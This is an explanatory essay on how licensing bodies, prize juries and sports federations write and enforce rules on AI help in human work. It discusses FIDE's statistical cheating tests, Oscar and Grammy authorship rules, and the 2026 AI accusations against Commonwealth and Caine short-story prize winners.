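# How Professional Bodies Set Rules for AI Use in Human Work

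## What professional bodies are and what kinds of AI rules they write

A professional body is an organisation that grants licences, prizes, titles or publication and sets conditions for them. Examples include state medical boards, academic journals, the juries of short-story prizes, the authorities that discipline lawyers and the federation that runs international chess. These organisations share a problem because artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work they vouch for.

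OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is a chatbot built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Since 2023 professional bodies have been writing, and often rewriting, rules on how much of a person's work such a program may do. Chess officials faced the question earlier, because chess engines, programs that find stronger moves than any human player, have existed for about two decades.

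### What outsiders learn from a credential

A patient cannot test a surgeon's knowledge before an operation, and the reader of a prize-winning novel did not watch its author write it, so both rely on somebody else to have checked. *Professional Licensure and Certification*, a guide by librarians at Illinois Tech, describes licences and certificates as a "reliable third party" attesting to a person's knowledge and proficiency, typically after an examination or a course of training. Governments award licences, which the law requires for the job. Professional organisations award certifications, which a worker can legally do without, as *Program Integrity Professional Licenses*, from UW-Stevens Point, explains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted more than 43 million people in the United States who held a licence or certification in 2018.

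Outsiders conclude from a licence that a person is competent, and from a prize that a person made a particular piece of work. AI help directly undermines the second conclusion, because if a language model wrote a winning story, the winner did not, however good the story is.

Competence is harder to determine because examiners infer it from one performance and conclude that the candidate will do about as well later. If she uses AI during the examination, they measure her and the program together and learn little about either. Using AI afterwards does less damage because a doctor who passed unaided still has the knowledge she showed, but the examination no longer resembles the way she works. In *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a talk to health-care regulators, Brad Sherman (2026) called this "the examination problem". A test assesses a person at one point in time, and candidates now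 study with tools that they cannot bring into the room.

| Body | What it can withhold | What outsiders conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prize jury | The prize | This person made this work |
| Academic journal | Publication | These people did this research and answer for it |
| Lawyers' disciplinary authority | A licence to practise law | This person is fit to represent clients |
| Medical board | A licence to practise medicine | This person is fit to treat patients |
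| Sports federation | A rating or title, and entry to competitions | This person plays at this strength |

### Where the power comes from

Prize juries and journals are private. Foundations fund the prizes, publishers own the journals, and anyone who enters or submits work accepts their conditions. Nobody has a right to win a prize or be published in a journal, so a jury can usually reject an entry on suspicion alone and owe the entrant only what its rules promise. It cannot stop the entrant from writing or entering the next competition. Taking back a prize or retracting an article is more serious because it is public and damages the person's reputation.

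Sports federations are also private, but they have much more power over the people under them. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, is a non-governmental organisation based in Lausanne, with national federations in 204 countries. Swiss law leaves associations largely free to write their own rules, and for a long time Swiss courts were reluctant to interfere in what they saw as the internal affairs of sport. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals from federations' decisions, notes in *Human Rights in Sport* (2023) that sports organisations are generally private-law entities, to which human rights law does not directly apply unless they choose to adopt it.

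A player barred by FIDE has no comparable federation to go to. The version of FIDE's *Ethics and Disciplinary Code* (2024) submitted to its General Assembly that year lists warnings, reprimands, fines of up to €50,000 and bans that ordinarily last from one month to 15 years. It also includes a lifetime ban from all chess activities for exceptional cases of repeated offending.

In each American state, the highest court controls who may practise law. The American Bar Association, a national association of lawyers, drafts Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states and the District of Columbia have adopted with changes, according to Rutgers Law School's *Legal Ethics Research Guide*. The association's ethics committee also publishes opinions interpreting the model rules. Judges find these highly persuasive, but they don't bind courts or disciplinary authorities. State bar associations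 publish opinions too, and the State Bar of Michigan, in *Opinions Interpreting MRPC*, describes its own as "advisory and non-binding". Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI, is therefore advice about rules that are binding because courts adopted them.

The same division appears in the penalties. The American Bar Association's *Rule 10* (2020), from a separate set of model rules on discipline, allows only a court to disbar or suspend a lawyer, and limits suspensions to three years. A disciplinary board can publicly reprimand a lawyer. For minor misconduct, disciplinary counsel (the official who investigates and prosecutes complaints) can privately admonish a lawyer if the lawyer consents and the chair of a hearing committee approves.

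Medical boards in the United States are part of state government. Each state legislature has passed a Medical Practice Act, which defines the practice of medicine and gives a board the authority to license doctors, investigate complaints and discipline offenders. The boards typically consist of volunteer doctors and members of the public, most of them appointed by the governor. Some boards are independent, and others sit inside a larger agency such as a health department. These details come from the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, published by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards but has none of their authority. "We don't license or discipline," said Sherman, who works for the federation but was speaking for himself. The federation's April 2024 report on AI in clinical practice is therefore nonbinding, as two lawyers pointed out on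 the legal news site JD Supra.

Sherman observed that when an AI tool acts within a licensed practitioner's practice, the medical board has authority over the practitioner, but its authority over the tool depends on the statute.

Political scientists call rule-making by non-state organisations "private governance". The term fits prize juries, journals and FIDE. It partly fits lawyers, whose association drafts the rules that courts then enact. It hardly fits doctors, because the only private body involved is a federation that makes recommendations.

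The difference matters most to someone facing an accusation. A law licence "must not be arbitrarily taken away", according to the commentary on the American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020). An accused lawyer has a right to notice of the charges, to counsel, to cross-examine witnesses and to appeal. A novelist under suspicion has only the rights that the prize's organisers choose to give her. Sports federations fall in between. Their athletes had few procedural rights until Swiss courts began to require some, and most of the improvement came between 1970 and 2000.

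### Four kinds of rule

Professional bodies have written four kinds of AI rules, and they sometimes combine them. The kinds differ in how much help from AI they allow. They differ at least as much in what an enforcer has to prove, which largely determines whether anyone can enforce them.

A prohibition bars AI help during a task. Suppose that a poetry society seats its finalists in a hall for three hours and allows no AI. To punish a finalist, the society has to prove only that she used AI in those three hours, not that the program's suggestions improved the poem or that she kept them. FIDE's prohibition is nearly as simple, but officials must also prove intent. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating to include the deliberate use of electronic devices or other outside sources of advice during a game, and they treat an attempt as the offence itself. A prohibition suits a supervised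 room, where somebody can search bags and watch the players. The same rule would be very hard to enforce if the poets wrote at home over a month.

Under a human-authorship rule, work qualifies only if a person wrote, performed or made it, wholly or in some stated part. For example, a hypothetical film festival might accept a screenplay only if a person wrote all the dialogue. A writer could then use a language model to research the period or plan the order of scenes without breaking the rule. To show a breach, the festival would have to prove that a program produced dialogue. Some cases would stay disputed even if the organisers knew every fact. If the writer asked a program for ten versions of a line, picked one and changed half its words, the organisers would have to decide what "wrote" means before they could say whether she broke the rule. Because human authorship is a condition of entry,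 they can ask the entrant to show that she met it, which gives them an advantage over an authority that wants to take away a licence.

A disclosure rule allows AI help if the person reports it. For example, a soil science journal might require authors to name any AI tool they used, and what they used it for, in a note at the end of each article. To enforce the rule, the editors would have to prove that the authors used AI in a way it covers and failed to report it. They can check what was reported by reading the note. Proving the use is as hard as under a prohibition, and harder in one respect, because the authors worked for months out of the editors' sight. The rule may also discourage disclosure, since an author who reports using AI invites questions, while one who hides it looks the same as one who used none. If editors or reviewers think less of papers with such a note, the rule puts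 authors who report their AI use at a disadvantage to those who hide it.

Responsibility rules allow AI help and hold the person answerable for the result as if she had used no AI, which avoids the problem of detecting AI use. For example, an institute of surveyors might let members draft reports with any program, provided that they answer for every measurement. If a boundary turns out to be two metres off, the institute has to prove that the report was wrong and that a careful surveyor would have caught the error, but not who or what made it. Some errors are easy to prove, such as citations of cases or papers that do not exist. These fabricated citations usually come from language models, and anyone with access to a library can expose them.

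The drawback of a responsibility rule is that it does not penalize good work, even if someone else or an AI did it. That may be acceptable to a surveyor's client, who paid for an accurate boundary, but it would defeat the purpose of a poetry prize, which honours a poet for writing the poem. Even in the licensed professions, a run of correct reports is weaker evidence that a surveyor knows her trade once a program can produce them.

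### Proving that someone used AI

Under the other three kinds of rule, the enforcer has to show that a program did some of the work. The enforcer can do this in broadly two ways. One is to examine the finished product, for example with an AI detector, which is software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. The other is to examine provenance evidence, which is evidence of how the work came about, such as drafts, notes, interviews with the author and file metadata (the record a computer keeps of when and how someone edited a file).

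How much you can trust an AI detector's result depends on its false positive rate and the base rate. The false positive rate is the share of human-made work that the detector wrongly flags as made with AI. The base rate is the share of all tested work that was made with AI. If the base rate is low, much of the flagged work may be human-made even when the false positive rate is also low.

Suppose a prize receives 10,000 stories and language models wrote 200 of them, a base rate of 2%. The organisers run a detector that catches 90% of the AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 180 AI stories and 98 human ones, so about a third of the flagged writers are innocent. If models had written 2,000 of the stories, the same detector would flag 1,800 AI stories and 80 human ones, and about one flagged writer in 24 would be innocent. A jury that does not know the base rate cannot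 tell which of these situations it is in.

Professional bodies differ in how much proof they require to find misconduct. Under the American Bar Association's model procedure, disciplinary counsel must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the balance of probabilities usual in civil cases but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. Under this procedure, an AI detector that is wrong about one in three of the writers it flags would not be enough to prove misconduct by itself.

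FIDE's rules are more quantitative than most. Its approved method compares a player's moves with those expected of an honest player of the same rating and expresses the difference as a Z-score, measured in standard deviations. For online games, a score above 4.25 creates a presumption of cheating, and if FIDE brings a case, the player has to prove her innocence. An honest player would reach that score about once in 100,000 times. Allowing for how often people cheat online, FIDE puts the odds of guilt at about 1,000 to 1. These figures imply a cheating rate of roughly 1%, if the test catches every cheat.

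FIDE's officials may also rely on a score as low as 2.50 if they have other evidence, such as a video recording. An honest player scores that high about once in 160 times. If 1% of players cheat and the score is the only evidence against a player, the odds that she is guilty are less than two to one. That is a good reason for FIDE not to rely on the score alone.

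## Film, music and game awards: human authorship as a condition of entry

Award organisers have no statistical check like FIDE's to determine whether a person wrote a screenplay or a song. They rely mostly on what entrants tell them and on their freedom to reject entries. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, and the Recording Academy, which gives the Grammys, now both require human authorship, though in different amounts. The much smaller Indie Game Awards barred generative AI outright, and in December 2025 its organisers withdrew two prizes, including the top one.

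### The Oscars rule and its rewriting

The film academy wrote its first AI rule after an awards season of arguments about the technology. The makers of *The Brutalist* had used AI to refine the actors' Hungarian accents, and the makers of *Emilia Pérez* had used it to blend the voice of its star, Karla Sofía Gascón, with a French singer's. Both films were competing for Oscars in February 2025, when eWeek's *Oscars Set New AI Disclosure as Generative Tech Creeps Into Filmmaking* described plans to make filmmakers disclose such uses. Adrien Brody later won Best Actor for *The Brutalist*.

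In April 2025, the governors of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences approved a clause on AI for the 98th awards. *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) states that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters were to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". The clause did not require anyone to disclose AI use, so voters might have to judge the human contribution without knowing how AI was used.

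A year later the governors added firmer conditions for the 99th awards, which cover films released in 2026. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limits the acting prizes to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and the writing prizes to "human-authored" screenplays. It also lets the Academy request more information about how filmmakers used AI and about human authorship. The older clause stayed in place for everything else (Euronews, 2026). The Academy explained that its rules had always changed along with technologies such as sound, colour and computer-generated imagery (NPR, *Academy announces major overhaul to rules*, 2026).

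The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, a fully AI-generated performer, and Val Kilmer's posthumous AI-generated performance in *As Deep as the Grave*, which The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) gives as an example. Brody would probably still qualify because he gave the performance and a program adjusted some of his vowels afterwards. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026) interprets the new conditions as excluding only entirely AI-generated work. The Academy has not said how much of an actor's voice or face a program can replace before the role no longer counts as "performed" by a human.

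### Who vouches for a screenplay

Neither the Academy's announcement nor the rule itself defines "human-authored". The rule, which Creative Bloq quotes, requires a film to have an explicit screenwriting credit in its legal billing (the contractual list of credits) and a screenplay authored by a human. How anyone would check this depends on the general entry procedures, which the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) set out in its complete rules for the 98th awards.

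Under those rules, producing companies certify the credits, and everyone with a "producer" or "produced by" credit signs the entry form. The stated purpose of the signatures is to make sure the producers know the criteria and deadlines, so they are much less than a sworn account of how the film was made. For the writing prizes, the film's representatives submit the final shooting script as a PDF. The rules do not ask for earlier drafts, so the Writers Branch Executive Committee has only the finished text and the name on it, which give little indication of who wrote which lines.

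The Academy permits AI in visual effects, and the committee for that prize judges "human artistry and skill" among other things. It also collects detailed evidence of how the work was made. A film's effects supervisor supplies a video explaining exactly what the team created. The ten films still in contention add written descriptions of their procedures and a reel that shows shots progressing from raw footage to finished image. For the 99th awards, Academy members must watch those reels before they vote in the final round. Under the 98th rules, the Academy asked for almost no such evidence in the field where it has since required a human author.

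The Academy may still request more information if "questions arise" about a film's use of AI, according to *The organization behind the Oscars*, a short news item on the new rules. Questions will probably arise when a crew member talks to a journalist, as happened with the accents in *The Brutalist*, or when a rival campaign spreads a rumour. The Academy is unlikely to question a writer who worked alone with a language model and told nobody.

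The Academy announced no specific penalty for falsely claiming human authorship, but its rules for the 98th awards let it declare any submission ineligible, and its decisions on eligibility are final. The rules for the 99th awards address inaccurate entries in one chapter, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award*. If the national committee that selected a film fails to give accurate information about its credits or production details, one paragraph makes disqualification automatic and another makes it optional. The chapter does not mention AI, but it would seem to cover a false screenwriting credit.

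### The Grammy test

The Recording Academy's *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026) covers recordings released between 31 August 2025 and 28 August 2026. Only human creators can be nominees or winners, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category. A work that contains AI material can compete if the human part is "meaningful and more than de minimis". The rulebook defines "de minimis" as "so minor as to merit disregard".

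The human contribution must also be relevant to the category. In a songwriting category, a person must have contributed meaningfully to the music, the lyrics or both, and in a performance category, to the performance. Whoever produced the AI material cannot be a nominee for that portion of the work. The Recording Academy already treats samples from older recordings in much the same way. A song with a sample can win a songwriting prize, but the people who wrote the sampled passage are not eligible for it.

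The Recording Academy's enforcement powers are also more explicit. Entrants certify that the information they supply is correct. The Academy can require the submitter or rights holder to provide more information, and can disqualify an entry if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the entry lacks the necessary human authorship. It can also revoke a nomination or a Grammy if it discovers that the entry broke the rules.

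### Two works under both sets of rules

Suppose a lyricist writes the words of a song, a music generator supplies the melody and backing, and a human singer records it. The song can compete in the Grammys' songwriting categories because a person wrote the lyrics. An entry must have both music and lyrics, but the AI rule does not require a person to have written both. The lyricist would be the nominee, and a friend who typed the prompts for the melody would not be nominated. The singer can enter the performance categories for her singing.

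If the lyricist replaces the singer with a synthetic voice, the recording is no longer eligible for the performance categories but can still compete for Song of the Year. A record with no audible human could therefore win one of the most prominent Grammys. An instrumental version would contain no human work, so it could not compete in any category.

It is less clear whether the same song could compete at the Oscars. The "human-authored" condition applies to screenplays, and Creative Bloq concluded that generative AI would apparently not disqualify an entry for Best Song. But the music rules for the 98th awards required both words and music to be original and written specifically for the film. Only the principal writers "responsible for the conception and execution of the work as a whole" could win, which excluded partial contributors. The only change to the song category that the Academy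 announced for the 99th awards concerns songs in the end credits.

A lyricist who uses a generated tune looks like a partial contributor. She could argue that she designed the whole song because she went through forty versions of the melody, chose one and shaped it. The Music Branch Executive Committee would have to decide. It would have some evidence, since every writer signs the submission and fills in a form describing contributions to the song. The eligibility rule about teams of songwriters may therefore exclude more AI music than the AI rule does.

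A screenwriter might give a language model a two-page outline, receive a full draft and spend four months rewriting it, with about a third of the model's lines left in the final script. If "human-authored" refers to the composition of the first draft, she fails. If it refers to the shooting script that the Academy receives, most of it is hers, and she may pass. If it only means that a human takes the credit and nobody else can claim it, she passes easily. All three readings are defensible, and the Writers Branch Executive Committee would have to choose one if it learned about the first draft. Whatever it decided, the film could still compete for Best Picture, where using AI neither helps nor harms its chances.

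The Grammys have no screenplay prize, so the nearest comparison is a lyric with the same history. The song would qualify because two-thirds of the words are the writer's own, which is far more than trivial. It would probably still qualify if only one-third were hers. If she had changed only a dozen words and put her name on the result, the Recording Academy would have good grounds to disqualify it. The test is whether the song contains enough human work, however much machine work it also contains. The film Academy's screenplay rule could mean the same thing, or it could come close to prohibiting AI drafting.

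### A prize withdrawn: *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

The Indie Game Awards excluded games made with any amount of generative AI. Their organiser, Six One Indie, stipulated that "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination", as The A.V. Club reported. In December 2025 the awards gave Game of the Year and Debut Game to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive. According to the organisers' statement, reproduced in Push Square's *PS5 Fave Expedition 33 Disqualified from Indie Game Awards* (2025), a Sandfall representative had agreed when entering the game that the studio used no generative AI in developing it. On the day the ceremony premiered, Sandfall confirmed that it had used AI-generated art in production, and the organisers disqualified the game.

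Both prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur*. Sandfall had by then patched the AI-generated images out of the game, but Outlook Respawn's *Indie Game Awards Disqualify Clair Obscur Over AI Use* (2025) noted that this made no difference. The organisers' rule covers how a studio develops a game, so removing the images later does not undo the breach.

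The studio supplied the decisive fact itself, so the organisers did not need to investigate. Players on X and Reddit had already spotted what they believed were AI-generated textures when the game came out, according to IBTimes UK's *Indie Game Awards Strip Clair Obscur*. Mashable's *Clair Obscur* (2025) reported that in July the game's producer, François Meurisse, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the team had used "some AI", but did not confirm that it was generative. The organisers could have asked about that remark months before the ceremony, but they seem to have relied on the assurance in the entry. Their statement leaves open whether Sandfall's representative gave that assurance dishonestly, did not know about the images, or thought that a few textures did not count.

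Because the rule banned AI use outright, the organisers only had to establish that AI had been used, and they acted within days. The case provides much less evidence about whether they could have caught a studio that kept quiet. The rule also treated a game with a few generated textures, since deleted, the same as one made entirely by a program. Under a test like the Grammys', *Clair Obscur* would almost certainly have kept both prizes. The outcome gives studios with similar textures in their files a reason not to confirm that they used AI.

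### How much human work is enough

Critics of the Oscars rule complain that nobody can measure "human-authored". Creative Bloq asked how the Academy would detect a writer who used AI to help with the process or who refined a generated script. One commenter it quoted thought the rule "can never realistically be enforced". Even if the Academy could detect AI use, it would still have to say how much a human-authored script can include.

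Award bodies use numerical thresholds in other rules. The 98th Oscars rules required an original score to make up at least 35% of the music in a film. To compete for most Grammys, an album must have more than 66% newly recorded playing time, down from 75% a year earlier. Anyone with a list of the tracks and their lengths can check these figures. Screenwriters also have numerical thresholds for authorship. In an old post about the Writers Guild's rules for screen credit, the screenwriter John August said a writer normally had to contribute 33% of the script, or 50% if the writer also took a credit as director or producer.

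Those percentages divide a script among people who each wrote a version of it. They would be hard to apply to one person and a program working in the same file, where the writer may accept a suggestion, cut half of it and ask for another. A share of the words would also miss much of what authorship involves. One writer might take her entire plot from a language model and phrase every line herself, while another plans each scene in detail and lets the model write the dialogue. Plenty of screenwriters would object to a word count that treated the first script as wholly human-authored and the second as barely so. A fixed percentage would also give entrants a minimum to aim for.

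The Academy lets its members judge the degree of human authorship in a film. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, wrote in May 2026 that this leaves voters to determine whether humans substantively drove a film's creative direction. "Humans have to be at the center of the creative process," said the Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, as reported by Euronews. Definition's *Oscars Takes Stance on AI* (2026) expected the Academy to evaluate the acceptable amount of AI case by case. Voters already judge acting and editing this way, without a formula.

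Judging human authorship by degree works for Best Picture, where each member can mark a film down a little for leaning on AI. It fails for screenplays, because eligibility is a yes-or-no matter that the Writers Branch's committee has to settle before members choose among the scripts. At the Grammys, too, the Recording Academy decides whether the human part is "meaningful". Even when the question does reach Oscar voters, they have little to go on. They see the finished film, and the Academy has not promised to pass on what it learns from its requests for information. Its more than 11,000 members could each have a different view of what counts as the heart of creative authorship, and because they vote in secret, their choices will not set precedents.

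A looser standard still does some good if the Academy's aim is to discourage studios from replacing actors and writers openly. Another commenter in Creative Bloq's article argued that a company that wants to sell a synthetic star cannot advertise her with awards she is not allowed to compete for. Such a company has to be open about what it is selling, so detection hardly matters. Sceptics in the same article replied that wholly generated films were never going to win these prizes. That was a fair description of the field in May 2026, but the objection weakens as generated work improves.

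The screenplay rule has not yet had a public test. Entries in the general categories for the 99th awards closed on 12 November 2026, so the Academy now has the first scripts the rule applies to.

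## Short-story prizes: accusations against winners in 2026

The organisers of two short-story prizes investigated their own winners in 2026. In May, readers accused the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. In October, a journalist made the same accusation against the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. Each organiser cleared the winner after a review of about a month. The Commonwealth prize's entry rules had no clause on AI, and Caine entrants had only vouched that their work was original, so it was unclear from the start how much AI help would have broken the rules.

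### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, an organisation of Commonwealth governments, runs a contest for unpublished stories that is free to enter, and the judges do not know the writers' names. The contest drew 7,806 entries in 2026, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The Foundation announced five regional winners on 13 May, according to Geeska's *How to read postcolonial writing* (2026). *Granta*, a British literary magazine that had published the winners for more than a decade, put their stories online.

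One winning story was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, about a rum-drinking farmer who finds an enchanted grove. The judges had praised its "precise yet richly evocative" language. Readers soon pointed to features of the prose that they associated with chatbots, and some posted results from AI detectors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged the story. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* called the evidence strong. The accusations spread to other winners within days.

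*Granta* made its own check, which persuaded few people. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the magazine had asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether the story was AI-generated, and Claude had answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The thevergetoday article *Ai writing granta commonwealth prize* objected that Claude is not a detection tool. Nobody had measured how often it gets such questions wrong, so its answer was weak evidence either way. Rausing conceded that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that the truth might never come out.

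The Foundation at first defended its winners by citing their own assurances. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026), statements issued that month, its director-general said that entrants confirm their submissions are their own original work, and that every shortlisted writer had personally said that they used no AI. The Foundation did not use AI detectors, because sending them unpublished fiction raised problems of consent and artistic ownership. It said the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust" until there was a reliable tool that could also handle unpublished work. Literary Hub's essay *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* called on the organisers to take responsibility and adopt an AI policy.

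In a fuller review, staff spoke in detail with all five regional winners about how they had written their stories, examined working drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir became the overall winner.

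This was sensible evidence to collect. People who write a story over several weeks usually leave drafts that differ, because they move scenes and cut sentences that did not work, and they can explain those changes. Someone who had pasted in a finished text would have had to invent that history after the accusation, which dated files make harder. But a writer can also consult a chatbot in one window and type in another, and the resulting drafts may look ordinary. How strongly the drafts support the winners depends on how much they changed from one to the next. Farook described them only in general terms, so outsiders have to rely on the Foundation's reading of them.

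The decision not to run a detector is harder to defend. Consent is a real obstacle to scanning thousands of unpublished entries, but a much smaller one for five stories whose authors were cooperating and could have been asked, especially when one of the stories was on a public website and strangers had already scanned it. Farook's other reason was that detectors cannot give conclusive evidence on their own. That is a reason not to rely on a score alone, which the Foundation was not going to do anyway. Without a score, the Foundation also lost the chance to explain it, for instance by asking Nazir about the passages that looked most suspicious. The Foundation has since begun talks with other organisations about how literary prizes should use detectors.

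*Granta* changed its editorial policy and ended the partnership. The Foundation said it respected the decision and would look for other places to publish its winners. The prize's verdict on who got the award did not oblige the magazine to keep printing the winning stories.

### The Caine Prize

The Caine Prize awards £10,000 a year to a short story by an African writer. Publishers submit the entries, which must be published stories of 3,000 to 10,000 words, according to the Caine Prize's *How to Enter*. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won in early October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter". *The Shallow Tales Review* had published the story in 2025, so anyone could copy it into an AI detector.

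The journalist Vauhini Vara ran the Caine Prize winner's story through Pangram, an AI detector. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram attributed the whole story to AI except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, heard of the allegation on Friday 9 October. That Sunday, *The Atlantic* published Vara's article and the trustees opened a review. Wakatama told the BBC that the magazine should have investigated further "before tainting the prize and tainting this winner" (*Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026).

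Kundizeza denied the accusation. "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter," he posted on X. He had earlier told the BBC that the idea came from a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, which he heard her read in Ghana. He combined it with his own family's troubles in Zimbabwe around 2002, when his father gave up accountancy to grow tomatoes.

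Wakatama had already taken a position on the evidence, telling Vara, "I want proof that does not come from a machine" (quoted in Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?*, 2026). She also said that if an African writer told her he was telling the truth, she would believe him, especially as the accusers came from outside. This was humane towards a new prizewinner, but awkward for the chair of the trustees to say when the trustees would have to decide the case. She was more moderate when she spoke to the BBC, saying she did not object to using AI to check entries, only to treating it as the "final arbiter".

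The Caine Prize's review went further than the Commonwealth's. Susi Owusu, the prize's interim director, led it, and its findings appear on the prize's *Press* page for 11 November. She and her colleagues interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, and an outside digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts. Kundizeza had created four Word documents before the final submission, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He began in April 2025 and finished in June, after much correspondence with the poet. He and his publisher both supplied documents showing how the story developed.

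The trustees found "no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI", let the award stand and declared the matter closed. Kundizeza said he felt "relieved" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

The most useful parts of this evidence are those that Kundizeza did not control. A writer can alter the dates on his own files, but the poet and the magazine would each have had their own copies of messages from 2025, more than a year before anyone accused him. Those messages make it very hard to believe that he invented the story's history afterwards. The 27 hours also work out at roughly 110 to 370 words an hour for a story of 3,000 to 10,000 words, which is a believable pace for composing fiction.

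That pace would also be believable for someone rewriting a machine's draft. Editing time measures how long somebody worked in a file and cannot show where the words came from. The content of the four documents would help most. If the earliest is a rough sketch whose sentences gradually turn into those of the published story, the drafts are about the strongest evidence of provenance possible. If all four are close to the final text, they add little. The trustees gave the number of drafts and the hours, but they did not publish the investigator's analysis or say which of these patterns the drafts followed. Their finding of "no evidence" is more cautious than the Commonwealth Foundation's statement that AI was not used, and it is probably the most that such a review can support. Nothing made public since contradicts it.

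### Why critics took the score seriously

Vara had also run the earlier Caine winners through Pangram, which rated every one of them entirely human. The prize dates from 2000, so most of those stories are older than ChatGPT, and people undoubtedly wrote them. They are a good control group because they are literary fiction by African authors that a Caine jury liked.

The group is small, though, at about 25 earlier winners. A detector that wrongly flagged one such story in ten would have only a 7% chance of passing them all, so the check makes a large bias against African fiction unlikely. But a detector that wrongly flagged one in fifty would pass them all about 60% of the time, and that error rate is far too high to justify taking away somebody's prize on a score alone.

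Vara also tested a story that Kundizeza published in 2021, and Pangram rated it fully human. She found its tone so different from the newer story's that she thought the same person might not have written both. Kundizeza replied that writers change styles and improve over five years. That is true, and a difference in tone is weak evidence. The score is stronger evidence, and it suggests that Pangram was not simply reacting to his English or his background. The poem excerpt was another small control, since Pangram singled out the one passage that everybody agrees Kundizeza did not write. However, this may have been easy because a poem looks unlike the prose around it.

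Vara also cited a study from the Free University of Brussels, which found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged English writing by non-native speakers. This counters an old complaint about detectors and undercuts Wakatama's remark that Pangram was "not yet tested". But the study recommended such tools only as an initial flag for further investigation. Its result also concerns people writing in a second language, which differs from literary prose in Caribbean or Zimbabwean English. The evidence on how often detectors err in general goes well beyond these two prizes.

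Vara's stylistic argument was the weakest. She noticed many metaphors and many sentences built on a contrast, such as one about a mother who reacts "not with anger, but with the quiet resignation" of someone who had expected bad news. Language models overuse both, but they learned them from human fiction. A Literary Hub essayist writing about the Commonwealth affair complained that social media detectives were flagging phrases the essayist had grown up reading and writing. Vara also called the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes", a remark quoted in allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026), but people wrote maudlin stories for centuries before language models existed.

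### The objection that the accusers chose their targets

Many African and Caribbean writers thought the accusations were racist. Wale Lawal, who founded the Nigerian magazine *The Republic*, called the *Atlantic* article "crazy, racist and wildly unethical". The Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo spoke of "literary stop-and-frisk". Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and literary events, listed Kundizeza with Nazir, Jerry Falade and Thélyson Orélien as Black authors under attack. Orélien, a Canadian-Haitian novelist, was out of the running for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, after allegations that he used AI, which he denies.

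These complaints combine two charges that need different evidence. One is that detectors make more mistakes with Black or African writers. Kundizeza suggested this when he told Mutsaka that AI was "in certain ways biased against us", though he admitted that he did not know the technology well. Vara's control group is evidence against a large bias of this kind, but it cannot rule out a small one.

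The other charge is that people scan African and Caribbean writers more often, and a better detector would not change that. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human stories, whoever wrote them, and suspicious readers scan 500 stories by African and Caribbean authors and 50 by Europeans. On average they will falsely accuse five people from the first group, and there is a 60% chance that they will accuse nobody from the second. Almost all the false accusations would fall on one group even though the detector was unbiased.

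It is hard to tell from the known cases whether anything like this is happening. Every Caine winner is African, so every accusation against one falls on an African. Latin American fiction has come under the same scrutiny. In late October, *El País* reported that Pangram rated a prize-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas 99% AI-generated (Tipismana Urbano, 2026, *The Part About the Machines*). That figure is a detector's estimate, like the one for "The Blue Fighter".

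The writers' best example was Philippe Jaenada, the French novelist who won the Goncourt in November and admitted the next day that he had used AI. The African literary site Brittle Paper reported in *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) that questions of double standards followed. Jaenada's voluntary admission shows that AI use was not confined to the group attracting most of the suspicion, but one white winner's case does not prove that readers would have scanned his work less. Settling whether there was a double standard would require counting whose work gets scanned, including the clean scans that nobody posts.

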